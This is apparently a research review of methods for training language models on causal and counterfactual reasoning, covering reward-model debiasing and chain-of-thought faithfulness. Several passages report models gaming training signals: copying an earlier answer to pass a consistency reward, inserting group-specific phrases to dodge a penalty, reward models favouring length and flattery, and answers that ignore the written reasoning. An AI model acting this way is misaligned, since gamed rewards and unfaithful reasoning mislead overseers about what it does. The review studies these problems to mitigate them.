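*Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores a factual and a counterfactual answer jointly, because a judgement about causes often needs both. In its main puzzle, Anna is happy if she gets at least 4 candies, and Bill is happy if he gets at least 6. Dave is happy if he gets at least 10, or if Anna and Bill are both happy. Suppose Anna gets 5, Bill 7 and Dave 3. Dave is happy, but he would not have been if Anna had been unhappy, so her happiness was necessary for his.

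In ten cases like this, a model might get two factual and two counterfactual answers wrong. It judges necessity correctly in eight cases if the errors fall on the same two cases, but in only six if they fall on four different ones. The error rate is 20% either way, so scoring the answers separately would not show the difference.

Necessity matters when both the cause and the effect occurred. When neither occurred, the question is whether the cause would have been sufficient to produce the effect. Two other measures cover the cases where only one occurred. The inconsistency rate is the share of cases the model misjudges, averaged over the four measures.

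The researchers built training data in three ways:

- **For SFT,** a language model that knows the right answer writes out a response to each factual and counterfactual question.
- **For DPO,** the model being trained answers each question several times, and right answers are the preferred ones.
- **For causal consistency feedback,** also a form of DPO, the model answers both questions in one dialogue, and the dialogue with the higher joint score is the preferred one.

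The joint score counts how many of the four measures come out right. A model gets 4 points if its factual and counterfactual answers are both right, 3 if only the factual answer is right, and 2 if the factual answer is wrong, regardless of the counterfactual answer.

In the candy puzzle, training on the joint score improved Phi-3 mini's answers to both kinds of question and its judgements of sufficiency. Training on only one kind of question reduced errors on those questions but did not improve its judgements of sufficiency.

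Hüyük and colleagues then tested transfer on three applied problems: breast cancer treatment, faults in power lines and a school mathematics question. The table shows the average inconsistency rate relative to the untrained model's, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Relationships in training → in the test | SFT, factual only | SFT, both kinds | DPO, both kinds | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
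| Same relationship | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Same cause, new effect | 1.30 | 1.14 | 1.42 | 1.80 |
| New cause, same effect | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| A→B and B→C, then A→C | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| A→B and A→C, then B→C | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| A→C and B→C, then A→B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Counterfactual practice carried over fairly well when the model had to combine two links it had practised into a chain. In the power-line problem, the error rate on counterfactual questions of this type fell from 27.1% to 20.3% after SFT on factual and counterfactual questions, but rose to 31.1% after SFT on factual questions alone.

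The large gains for a new cause of the same effect are less impressive, because the factual question is the same in training and testing. Counterfactual practice added almost nothing in the cancer problem, where counterfactual errors fell from 28.9% to 20.4% after SFT on both kinds of question and to 20.9% after SFT on factual questions alone.

Training did not transfer to a new effect of the same cause. In the cancer problem, training on the joint score raised the factual error rate from 23.6% to 80.2%. Guessing on yes/no questions would give an error rate of about 50%, so the model was probably applying a rule it had learned for the old effect. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, also found that simple fine-tuning can be a poor way to teach counterfactual reasoning and often degrades a model's stored knowledge.

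Joint scoring requires someone to know the right answers. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a consistency check instead. The model answers a question, changes something in it and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. The first and third answers should agree. Most models became more accurate on altered school mathematics problems when answers were resampled until these two agreed, but there was little or no gain on the original problems.

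This check is easy to exploit as a training reward, because the model can see its first answer when it writes the third and can copy that answer. Lin and colleagues observed this in a small Llama model they deliberately trained for too long, and recommend stopping training early. Generating the three answers separately would prevent copying, but a model that makes the same mistake twice would still pass.

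### Does a model use the graph it writes?

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) train models to write out a causal graph before they reason. Their training set, CausalDR, comes from CLadder, the test of formal causal inference that Gui and Ji also used. In one CLadder question, a husband influences his wife and an alarm clock, and the wife also influences the clock. Given the probabilities, the model must say whether the husband's direct effect on the clock is positive.

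The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 each question with the correct graph, and it wrote out the variables, the arrows, the reasoning and an answer. They kept the 6,357 examples whose answers matched the known ones. They then expanded these to 25,368 by shuffling the order of the variables and arrows, so the set has only about one distinct problem for every four examples.

The table compares accuracy (%) on CLadder for the best prompting method without training, SFT on answers alone, and SFT on the full examples. The last column gives the average mark GPT-4o-mini gave the graphs the models wrote before and after training on the full examples.

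| Model | Best prompting | Answers only | Graph, reasoning and answer | Mark for graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9 | 87.3 | 95.3 | 8.49 → 9.56 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.3 | 74.9 | 92.4 | 8.97 → 9.17 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 52.3 | 69.6 | 72.5 | 7.10 → 8.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6 | 67.6 | 92.8 | 7.53 → 9.43 |

Li and colleagues credit the explicit graph for these gains, but the comparison cannot show this because the answers-only version leaves out the reasoning as well as the graph. The scores suggest that the gains came from the reasoning, since R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote graphs almost as good before training as after it, yet its accuracy rose by 18 points. CLadder questions also state the graph's arrows in words, so writing the graph is mostly copying. The models probably lacked the ability to calculate with the graph.

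The gains were much smaller on other tests. On WIQA, which asks how a change would affect a process described in a paragraph, Llama's accuracy was 3.3 points above that of the best prompting method, or seven more right answers out of 212.

One could test whether the answer depends on the written graph by deleting or reversing an arrow in it and letting the model continue. If the model uses the graph, its answer should change to the one that the altered graph implies. Li and colleagues' main experiments measure the quality of the graphs and the accuracy of the answers. These measurements don't show whether the model uses the graph, because it could write a perfect graph and then work out the answer from the question alone.

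*Breaking the Chain* gives some reason to suspect this, since the models it tested often kept their answers when the researchers edited an intermediate structure. Firmer instructions to follow the structure helped only a little, but having an external tool compute the answer from the structure helped considerably. A program could likewise compute the answer from a causal graph. This would ensure that the answer depends on the written graph, though the language model could still write the wrong graph.

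### Causal skill and causal structure

Good results on causal problems are not evidence about whether a model's own answers follow the intended graph, because solving such problems is a skill and following the graph is a matter of the model's structure. In the stamps problem, a model might correctly work out how many stamps Tom would have had if his aunt had given him 9. It might even explain that a user's guess cannot change the number of stamps. It could still answer 27 because the user guessed 27. Conversely, a model that always takes its answer from its written reasoning may be very bad at counterfactual questions.

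In *Correlation or Causation*, RLVR on ordinary mathematics made Qwen2.5-3B less sensitive to wrong suggestions on several tasks, even though none of the training problems was about causes. Lu and colleagues trained 3B models only on causal questions, and afterwards many of the models' answers no longer came with a calculation that could have produced them. Astorga and colleagues caution that transfer to new problems does not guarantee that a model has learned fully invariant causal mechanisms.

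To find out whether practice on causal questions changes the structure, researchers would have to run the editing tests on both ordinary and causal questions. They would also have to compare the model with one that had the same amount of RLVR on problems without causal content.

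## Can a penalty stop a model from responding to an irrelevant cause?

A model trained on causal questions may still copy the user's guess. A causal regulariser targets this copying directly by penalising output that varies with a factor someone has declared irrelevant. Training then reduces the penalty by weakening that factor's causal effect on the output.

### What invariance implies for ordinary data

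Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, defined the goal formally. Let Z be the irrelevant factor, X the text and f the model. X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and nothing else had changed. The model is counterfactually invariant to Z if, except in cases with probability zero,

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

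In the stamps example, anyone can write the same problem with two different guesses and compare the answers. This comparison is harder to make with film reviews. If genre is the irrelevant factor, we would need the review that the same critic would have written if the comedy had been a horror film, and that review does not exist.

Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for consequences of invariance that can be observed when each text comes with only one value of Z. They found that an invariant model's predictions must be statistically independent of Z, either overall or among texts with the same label, depending on how the data arose.

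**The label causes the text.** A critic forms an opinion of a film and then writes the review. Suppose 80% of romances and 40% of horror films get positive reviews. A model that correctly identifies every critic's opinion from the review, without using the genre, will predict "positive" at the same rates. A penalty on the overall difference between genres would discourage these correct predictions. The penalty should instead compare predictions across genres separately for positive and negative reviews.

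**The text causes the label, and something else affects both the label and Z.** Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, and the model should predict the votes without using the review's sentiment. Suppose book buyers write only positive reviews and find every review helpful, while shoe buyers write only negative reviews and find only the detailed ones helpful. Half of the reviews in each group are detailed. A model that looks only at detail predicts "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so the overall comparison correctly shows no dependence on sentiment. But among the reviews that readers found helpful, only half of the positive ones are detailed, while all of the negative ones are. A penalty applied within each label would therefore punish this model even though it ignores sentiment.

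**The text causes the label, but the sample is selective.** Suppose instead that the votes depend only on detail, and the website has deleted most of the unhelpful negative reviews. The remaining negative reviews are more detailed on average, so the same model's predictions differ by sentiment overall. The predictions don't differ by sentiment among reviews with the same label, so comparing within each label is correct again.

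The overall comparison gives a marginal penalty, and the comparison within each label gives a conditional one. Veitch and colleagues tested both on BERT. In one experiment, they marked the words "the" and "a" in Amazon reviews so that the marks correlated with the star rating, then switched the marks. With the conditional penalty, which is correct for ratings, as few as 1.4% of predictions changed. The marginal penalty achieved 2.8% at best, and reduced sensitivity only with a large loss of accuracy. In another experiment, the model had to predict whether a product was clothing, and they swapped positive and negative adjectives. The marginal penalty was wrong here because the product's category influences the text, and it made the model more sensitive to the swaps.

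Even the right penalty enforces only a consequence of invariance. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independence conditions limits how often changing Z changes the output. For example, suppose a model's output is 0 or 1, and it copies Z on half of all inputs and gives the opposite on the other half. The output is then 1 half of the time whatever Z is, so it is independent of Z, yet changing Z would change every output. A network would have to balance opposite errors to reach this state, and Veitch and colleagues' swaps did change fewer predictions under the right penalty. But a low penalty alone is not evidence of invariance, so someone still has to change the factor and check whether the output changes.

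Fawkes and Evans also prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only variables that Z does not affect. So if Z affects every input variable, the only invariant functions are constant.

### Reward models that ignore length and flattery

Chatbot developers often use a reward model, a network that scores responses. They train it on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, and then use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot write responses that score highly. If people tended to prefer longer responses, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the chatbot will become long-winded.

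Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add Veitch's penalty to the training of the reward model. They sort responses into bins by the irrelevant factor, for instance 10 to 30 bins by length, and penalise differences between the bins' distributions of scores:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + λ × (sum of MMD over pairs of bins)

Here r is the score, and σ turns a difference in scores into the probability that people prefer the first response. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures the distance between two distributions. Its square is the average similarity of two scores from the first bin, plus the same average for the second bin, minus twice the average similarity of two scores from different bins. A common choice for the similarity of scores a and b is exp(−(a − b)²/2), which is 1 for equal scores and close to 0 for distant ones.

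Suppose two short responses score 0 and 1 and two long ones score 2 and 3. The average similarity is 0.80 within each bin and 0.22 between them, so the penalty is 0.80 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.22 = 1.16. It would be 0 if both bins had the same scores. MMD can also detect differences between bins with the same mean. If one bin has scores of 0 and 3 and the other has 1 and 2, the penalty is 0.57.

Now suppose people preferred a long response to a short one in both pairs, and each long response scores 2 points more than the short one it was paired with. The preference loss is 0.13 per pair. If the model gave all four responses the same score, the preference loss would be 0.69 per pair and the penalty would be zero. Counting each pair of bins once, equal scores give the lower total loss when λ is above about 0.49. This holds whether people preferred the long responses for their length or because they were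 better.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B with a marginal and a conditional version of the penalty. The conditional version compares bins separately among chosen and rejected responses. The table shows how the resulting models behaved. For concept bias, they edited review datasets so that all positive reviews mentioned one concept, such as food. The concept bias figures are averages over three concepts, ignoring sign, and the accuracies are for reviews that mention the concept.

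| Measure | No penalty | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery: prompts where all 50 responses contained the phrase | 92.7% | 62.6% | 19.8% |
| Concept bias, Yelp (accuracy) | 13.9 (70%) | 3.8 (98%) | 0.6 (99%) |
| Concept bias, IMDB (accuracy) | 18.2 (74%) | 11.7 (88%) | 6.2 (58%) |
| Concept bias, Amazon (accuracy) | 9.9 (67%) | 2.3 (65%) | 1.8 (82%) |
| Discrimination by age, race and gender | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

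The penalty reduced every bias in the table, but some of these reductions are weaker evidence than they appear. On IMDB, the conditional version brought accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing, and a model whose predictions are nearly random can show little bias.

The flattery test measures whether a model uses a stock phrase. Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones. The user in their prompts always suggests the correct answer, so the phrase is always true. A model that has stopped using it might still agree with a user who suggests a wrong answer.

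The conditional penalty did better in this test, which fits Veitch's theory. The researchers added the phrase based on which response was already labelled as chosen, so the label influenced the text. When people read two responses and then choose one, the text influences the label, and the marginal penalty may be the right one.

Across many training runs, models trained with the causal penalty tended to win more comparisons than models that wrote responses of the same length but were trained by simply subtracting points for long responses. Reward models with a larger λ also ranked shorter responses higher. This corrects a bias towards long responses, but too large a λ could create a bias towards short ones.

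### When the factor sometimes matters

An answer's length may be relevant to its quality, since a long answer may be better because it explains more. Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to judge, for each application, whether a correlation is spurious. Wang and colleagues claim to teach the model "true" causes, but they explain in a footnote that "true" means what the user believes to be true, so the penalty enforces the user's belief even if it is wrong.

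Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used human judgements to assess how much each feature should matter. They had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. A good reward model should prefer the exaggerated version about as often as people do, even if that isn't half of the time. Reward models strongly favoured lists, for example, but people mostly agreed with them. For vagueness and jargon, the models disagreed with most of the judges on more than half of the pairs.

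To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained them on extra pairs in which the exaggerated response was the rejected one. On average, the share of pairs where the model disagreed with the majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Because the exaggerated response is always rejected in these pairs, training on too many of them could make a model reject lists more often than people do.

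Another problem is that nobody can list every irrelevant feature in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid needing such a list in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their reward model splits its internal summary of a response into two parts and computes the score from only one of them. They train a second scorer to predict people's preferences from the other part, and adjust that part during training to make those predictions fail. Additional terms limit how much information each part can hold.

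In one test, the researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the chosen training responses and 20% of the rejected ones, then added the phrase to test responses at random. An ordinary reward model's accuracy on its usual test sets fell by 11.4 percentage points, while their model's fell by only 1.7.

The reason the method works is less clear. The opening phrase predicts preferences in the training data, so nothing in those data indicates that it is irrelevant, and the second scorer pushes predictive features out of the unused part. The limits on information probably account for much of the effect. Without them, accuracy in this test fell from 70.6% to 46.0%, which is worse than guessing.

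*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that starts from the qualities that should matter instead of the irrelevant ones. A language model lists the qualities that make a good answer to a given question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version, much as classifiers learned from film reviews edited to change their labels.

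To teach indifference to style, Crome takes two answers and pairs them with an unrelated question. Neither answer is of any use now, so the right verdict is a tie. If d is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

This is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points. Unlike MMD, it compares two particular answers and needs no bins.

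Crome raised the accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma-2-9B from 81.2% to 87.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Another method that also adds training pairs reached 82.5%. Crome also did better on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording and irrelevant additions, none of which it had trained on. But Crome's accuracy dropped by 19.8% from the original test to the altered one, nearly as much as the other method's 21.5%, so its lead on altered text comes mostly from being more accurate in general.

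Adding ties improved results over training on the quality edits alone. But both answers in each tie are irrelevant to the question, so the model has to extend the indifference to style it learns there to relevant answers. Clear formatting might deserve credit only in a relevant answer, and the model cannot learn that from the ties. The method also relies on the language model's list of qualities, though a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, still produced a gain, with RewardBench accuracy of 85.2%.

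### Equal rewards for matched prompts

Even a reward model that judges responses well can teach a chatbot to treat people differently, because its scores also depend on the prompt. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, using 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a Black or a white person, or a woman or a man. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on conversations that mentioned no people, producing a model with little demographic bias. They then trained it with GRPO and a widely available reward model.

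The ordinary version of this training made responses more helpful by the reward model's standard but also more biased. Of the five versions, it produced the largest gap between groups in yes/no decisions and the lowest accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment. Other language models also rated the trained model's open-ended responses as less even-handed than before training. The model looked less biased than before on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, so a developer who used only that test would have missed the problem. The experiments cover one small model and one reward model, and bias may increase less in a model that is more biased to begin with.

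The reward model's scores may explain this. The reward model gave the same response about 0.24 points more when the prompt mentioned a white person rather than a Black one, or a man rather than a woman. GRPO cancels this constant bonus because it compares only responses to the same prompt. But responses also scored about 0.09 points higher for race and 0.15 for gender under the prompt they were written for. This second bonus does not cancel, and it rewards the model for tailoring its answers to the group.

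Demir and colleagues' first remedy penalises differences between the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts, so it also penalises harmless changes in wording, such as "he" to "she". The model learned to keep most words the same but insert short phrases about the person's group, after which the responses diverged. When users asked how to reach a savings goal, for example, the model told only the Black user about programmes run by Black-led institutions and churches.

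Comparing rewards avoids penalising harmless rewording. If μ and μ′ are the average rewards for responses to the two prompts, reward expectation matching minimises

½ (μ − μ′)²

In GRPO, this becomes a correction to each response's reward:

corrected reward = usual reward − α × (μ − μ′) × (response's score − average score of the others in its group)

Suppose α is 0.1 and the first prompt's responses score 1 point more on average than the second's. A response to the first prompt loses 0.2 if it scores 2 points above the others, which weakens the incentive to improve further. The sign is reversed for the second prompt, so a response with the same lead gains 0.2.

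The two averages come from different prompts, though, and the reward model's scores aren't comparable across prompts. An improved version therefore scores both sets of responses under the same prompt. A program swaps the gendered or racial words in the responses to the man's prompt, and the reward model scores them as responses to the woman's prompt. The method then does the same in the other direction.

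Comparing matched prompts is a stricter test than measuring the distance between bins, because a bias towards one group on some questions cannot cancel out a bias against it on others. But equal average rewards do not guarantee invariance, since two different answers can receive the same score.

The improved version received the highest ratings for open-ended responses and kept most of the gain in helpfulness. The ratings are noisy, however. Agreement among the three language models that gave them was only fair, between 0.26 and 0.39 after correction for chance, where 1 is perfect. All the methods slowed the growth of the model's bias, but none restored it to its low starting level.

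Sometimes an answer should depend on the person's group. Demir and colleagues worked with domain experts on a labelling policy, and a language model applied it to each pair. The answer should be the same for 1,737 of the 2,582 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions. It should differ for 379, such as requests for notable women or men in film. Either approach is acceptable for the other 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date. The researchers acknowledge that people can dispute these labels, and they are withholding their rating guidelines to avoid presenting them as ground truth.

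When they trained on a mixture of prompts, they applied the correction only to pairs that should receive the same answer. For prompts where the group matters, ratings of the responses stayed close to their starting level, while ordinary GRPO lowered them. But the gap in yes/no decisions grew as much as under ordinary GRPO, and the model trained with the correction got fewer of the multiple-choice questions that call for different treatment right.

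## Can altered chains of thought teach a model to rely on its reasoning?

Penalties for length or flattery teach a model to ignore something. Training a model to rely on its written reasoning must instead teach it to change its answer when that reasoning changes. In the stamps problem, if someone changes "20 + 8" in the chain of thought to "20 − 8", a model that normally answers 28 would have to answer something else.

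Paul, West and colleagues (2024) developed FRODO, an early method of this kind, in *Making Reasoning Matter*. They first measured how much twelve existing models relied on their chains of thought.

### Swapping chains between questions

The measurement uses pairs of similar questions. One question from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, asks whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan (no). GPT-4 rewrote it to ask about Neptune instead (yes). For the school word problems of GSM8K, the researchers replaced the numbers. Each version of a question has its own chain of thought, and the test swaps them:

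indirect effect = accuracy(original question, original chain) − accuracy(original question, other chain)

direct effect = accuracy(original question, original chain) − accuracy(other question, original chain)

The indirect effect rises when a model takes its answer from the chain, for example when it answers that Poseidon is similar to Vulcan after being given the chain about Neptune. Switching to "yes" when only the question changes raises the direct effect, because the model has then taken its answer from the question. This works only if the answer to the original question counts as correct throughout.

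The table gives both effects in percentage points for some of the models.

| Model | Who wrote the chains | StrategyQA, indirect / direct | GSM8K, indirect / direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | itself | 40.0 / 22.2 | 21.0 / 30.0 |
| ChatGPT | itself | 15.3 / 9.1 | 56.3 / 1.0 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 2.6 / 13.6 | 57.8 / 16.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 | 24.5 / 25.0 | 27.5 / 8.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-4 | 8.4 / 30.5 | 1.4 / 36.7 |
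| Flan-T5-11B | GPT-4 | 36.9 / 35.7 | 31.2 / 12.2 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that language models do not reliably use their reasoning. They also suspect that training on human preferences discourages faithful reasoning, because the chat version of Llama 2 relied far more on the question than on the chain of thought. But ChatGPT and Stable Vicuna, which were also trained on human preferences, relied mostly on the chain of thought on GSM8K.

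Both effects are drops in accuracy, so they share a weakness with Bao and colleagues' test. If a model is often wrong to begin with, its accuracy can't drop much. Longer problems are usually harder, so this may explain why Llama-3-70B's indirect effect on GSM8K fell from 66.9 points on two-step problems to 37.5 on six-step ones. Paul and colleagues instead think that longer reasoning is less faithful.

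The swapped chains also obviously don't match the question. A careful reader given a question about Vulcan and a chain about Neptune would ignore the chain, and the test would count this as a failure to use it.

### One model writes, another answers

FRODO uses two small models. The first writes a chain of thought for a question, and the second reads both and gives the answer. GPT-3.5 supplied the training chains, and the researchers kept only questions that it had answered correctly.

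DPO trains the first model to prefer a correct chain of thought to an irrelevant or counterfactual one. A counterfactual chain leads to a different answer. For example, one question is whether members of the Green Party of England and Wales can vote in the USA. In its counterfactual chain, the party is registered in the USA and people who live in England can vote in the USA.

The second model minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

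answer loss = −log P(right answer | question, correct chain)

counterfactual loss = −log P(other answer | question, counterfactual chain)

ranking loss = max(0, IE + 1)

The counterfactual loss does the most to stop the model from answering based on the question alone. It trains the model to answer that Green Party members can vote in the USA whenever the chain implies it. Because the same question now has two different right answers in the training data, the model has to use the chain to determine which one to give.

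In the ranking loss, IE is the right answer's logit (the raw score that a model converts into a probability) after the correct chain minus its logit after the counterfactual chain. The stated aim is to make this difference large, but the formula in the paper penalises a large difference. If the right answer scores 5 after the correct chain and 3 after the counterfactual one, IE is 2 and the loss is 3. If the scores are swapped, IE is −2 and the loss is 0, so training would raise the right answer's score after a counterfactual chain. The usual ranking loss, max(0, 1 − IE), gives 0 in the first case and 3 in the second. The formula is probably a misprint and not an error in the experiments, because removing the ranking loss made the results worse.

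FRODO was more accurate than SFT on the same kind of chains for all four models on all four datasets. QuaRel asks how one quantity affects another, and the last two datasets contain school science questions. The table gives accuracy (%) with SFT and then with FRODO.

| Model | StrategyQA | QuaRel | OpenBookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large (0.8B) | 63.6 → 68.4 | 77.7 → 83.4 | 65.5 → 70.2 | 59.4 → 64.2 |
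| T5-3B | 65.1 → 82.1 | 84.2 → 93.5 | 73.3 → 80.1 | 72.0 → 75.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 79.4 → 81.5 | 68.4 → 73.5 | 62.8 → 71.4 | 54.6 → 63.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2 → 81.9 | 70.8 → 78.2 | 83.5 → 84.9 | 70.1 → 72.3 |

Removing any one of FRODO's components lowered T5-large's average accuracy, by 1.8 points for DPO, 2.8 for the ranking loss and 3.1 for the counterfactual loss. Some of the gain carried over to new data. T5-3B trained on OpenBookQA scored 69.4% on StrategyQA with FRODO and 67.6% with SFT.

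Higher accuracy could come from better chains alone, so Paul and colleagues also measured the indirect effect in T5-3B, using chains written by GPT-4.

| Training of T5-3B | StrategyQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|
| SFT with chains | 32.2 | 29.2 |
| FRODO | 39.9 | 31.2 |
| FRODO without the ranking loss | 36.2 | 30.6 |
| FRODO without the counterfactual loss | 34.6 | 28.7 |

The indirect effect rose by 7.7 points on StrategyQA and 2.0 on QuaRel. But T5-3B's accuracy rose by more, 17.0 and 9.3 points, and a more accurate model has more accuracy to lose. As a share of the accuracies in the previous table, the indirect effect stayed at 49% on StrategyQA and fell from 35% to 33% on QuaRel. This comparison is rough because both versions may have been more accurate with GPT-4's chains than with their own. If they were about equally accurate with those chains, the improvement is real. Otherwise, FRODO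 may have produced a more accurate model that depends on its chain no more than before.

The second model also still sees the question, so the design doesn't rule out a direct causal path from question to answer. The researchers measured direct effects in the twelve existing models but reported only indirect effects in their robustness results for FRODO. They also noticed that the SFT model often copied its answer from the chain, because correct chains for multiple-choice questions tend to contain the answer. Copying produces a high indirect effect without the model following any reasoning.

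### Rewarding any change of answer

Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularisation (CSR), from Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, works with a single model and needs no alternative answer. Each training step on a question goes as follows:

1. The model writes a chain of thought. The program records the probabilities it then gives to the possible answers, and computes the ordinary loss for the right one.
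2. A small second network, the editor, changes an operator in the chain, for instance + to −.
3. A checker confirms that the original chain was valid and the edited one is not. If either check fails, only the ordinary loss counts.
4. The model reads the question with the edited chain, and the program records the new answer probabilities.
5. The program subtracts the distance between the two sets of probabilities from the loss:

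total loss = −log p(right answer) − λ × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum over all answers of each answer's probability before the edit times the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to its probability after the edit.

Suppose the model gives 28 a probability of 0.9 after the intact chain and 0.2 after the edited one, with the rest on 12. Then

D = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.354 − 0.208 ≈ 1.15 nats

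A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The researchers set λ to 0.5, so the total loss is 0.105 − 0.573 = −0.468. If the edit had left the probabilities unchanged, the loss would have been 0.105.

The definition of an operator depends on the task. In logic puzzles the editor can invert a rule, and in programming it can change "<" to "<=", but only if the change makes at least one of the program's tests fail. The editor is also trained, with a reward for edits that change the answer probabilities a lot and a penalty for long edits.

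The main measure, Counterfactual Outcome Sensitivity (COS), is the percentage of correctly answered questions for which such an edit changes the answer. Counting only correct answers avoids much of the accuracy problem that affects FRODO's results. The table gives results for Llama-2-13B on GSM8K.

| Training | Accuracy | COS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 22.4% |
| Imitating verified reasoning | 82.1% | 45.7% |
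| Reward for each correct step | 81.7% | 52.3% |
| CSR | 80.5% | 85.1% |

The gains were similar on ProofWriter (19.8% to 82.3%) and on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several documents (25.1% to 84.6%). Accuracy was about one point lower. But when the researchers sampled several chains per question and took the most common answer, CSR was more accurate on GSM8K (85.7% against 84.1%). Perhaps mistakes vary more when answers follow their own chains, so a vote can cancel them out.

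### What the sensitivity score measures

CSR trains a model to change its answer after a small edit that invalidates the chain, and COS measures how often the answer changes after such an edit. A large gain in COS is therefore unsurprising. It shows that the training worked, but is little evidence of how it worked.

Stronger evidence comes from kinds of edit that were not in the training data. On GSM8K, a model trained on edits to arithmetic operators had a sensitivity of 71.4% to swapped comparison signs and 64.2% to swapped quantifiers such as "all" and "some", compared with 12.3% and 8.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. On HotpotQA, a model trained on swapped names reached 76.8% for words like "before" and "after", and 73.5% for causal connectives. So CSR teaches more than a reaction to particular symbols. But the gains are smaller on new datasets. A model trained on GSM8K reached 49.3% on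 SVAMP, another set of school word problems, compared with 28.1% without CSR.

Akter and colleagues also tested for the opposite fault, where a model changes its answer after any edit. Paraphrasing left the answer unchanged in 94.3% of HotpotQA cases with CSR and 78.2% without it, so the model trained with CSR did not score well simply by changing its answer after every edit.

A model can still score well in subtler ways without following the chain's reasoning, because neither the loss nor COS specifies what the new answer should be. If the edited chain reads "20 − 8", a model earns the same credit for 12 as for 500. A model would score 100% if it worked out 28 from the question, checked whether the chain agreed, and gave some other number when it did not. Its answer would depend on the chain but also directly on the question, and when the chain was intact, it would compute the answer from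 the question alone. FRODO's counterfactual loss is stricter because it specifies the answer that the altered chain supports.

The paper offers a proof that CSR forces models to abandon shortcuts. One step of the proof is that the CSR term provides no gradient for the shortcut feature, meaning it pushes the model neither toward the shortcut nor away from it. If so, the term can only strengthen the model's response to the chain of thought, without weakening the shortcut.

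The editor's changes may also teach a model to depend on the end of the chain rather than on the reasoning as a whole. The editor made 72% of its edits in the final step, compared with 30% for random swaps. A model could therefore fit much of the training data by using only the last equation.

The divergence has no upper bound. In the example, lowering the probability of 28 after the edit from 0.2 to 0.001 raises D to 5.9, and lowering it to 0.000001 raises D to 12.1, although the model's answer changed long before. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by making the model more and more certain that its original answer is wrong. In practice, this did little damage at λ = 0.5, but at λ = 1 accuracy fell to 76.8% and sensitivity to 78.9%. Training with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a maximum, gave 83.7% sensitivity and 80.3% accuracy. The bounded version performs almost as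 well, so it looks like the safer choice.

A more serious problem is that the paper's numbers are sometimes inconsistent. For Llama-2-13B with ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, sensitivity is 22.4% in one table and 15.7% in another, although both tables give the same accuracy, 81.3%. CSR's GSM8K results, broken down by type of case, average about 80%, not 85.1%. On HotpotQA, CSR scores 84.6% in the main results and 80.5% in the comparison of training costs. These discrepancies are too small to erase a gain of about 60 points, but they make the exact figures unreliable.

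No independent replication of CSR seems to have appeared. The researchers promised to release their code once the paper was accepted. The abstract of the January 2026 revision, retitled *Causal Consistency Regularization*, still reports gains of up to 70 points. The most similar method, *LIFT* (2025), replaces a reasoning step with an irrelevant fact, scores how far this disrupts the answer, and fine-tunes mainly on the highest-scoring examples. LIFT supports the general idea that altered chains can guide training, but because it is a different method, it doesn't support CSR's results.

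### When a model is right to ignore its chain

People who rely on their reasoning also check it and correct the mistakes they find. FRODO and CSR both assume instead that a false step will mislead a model that relies on its reasoning.

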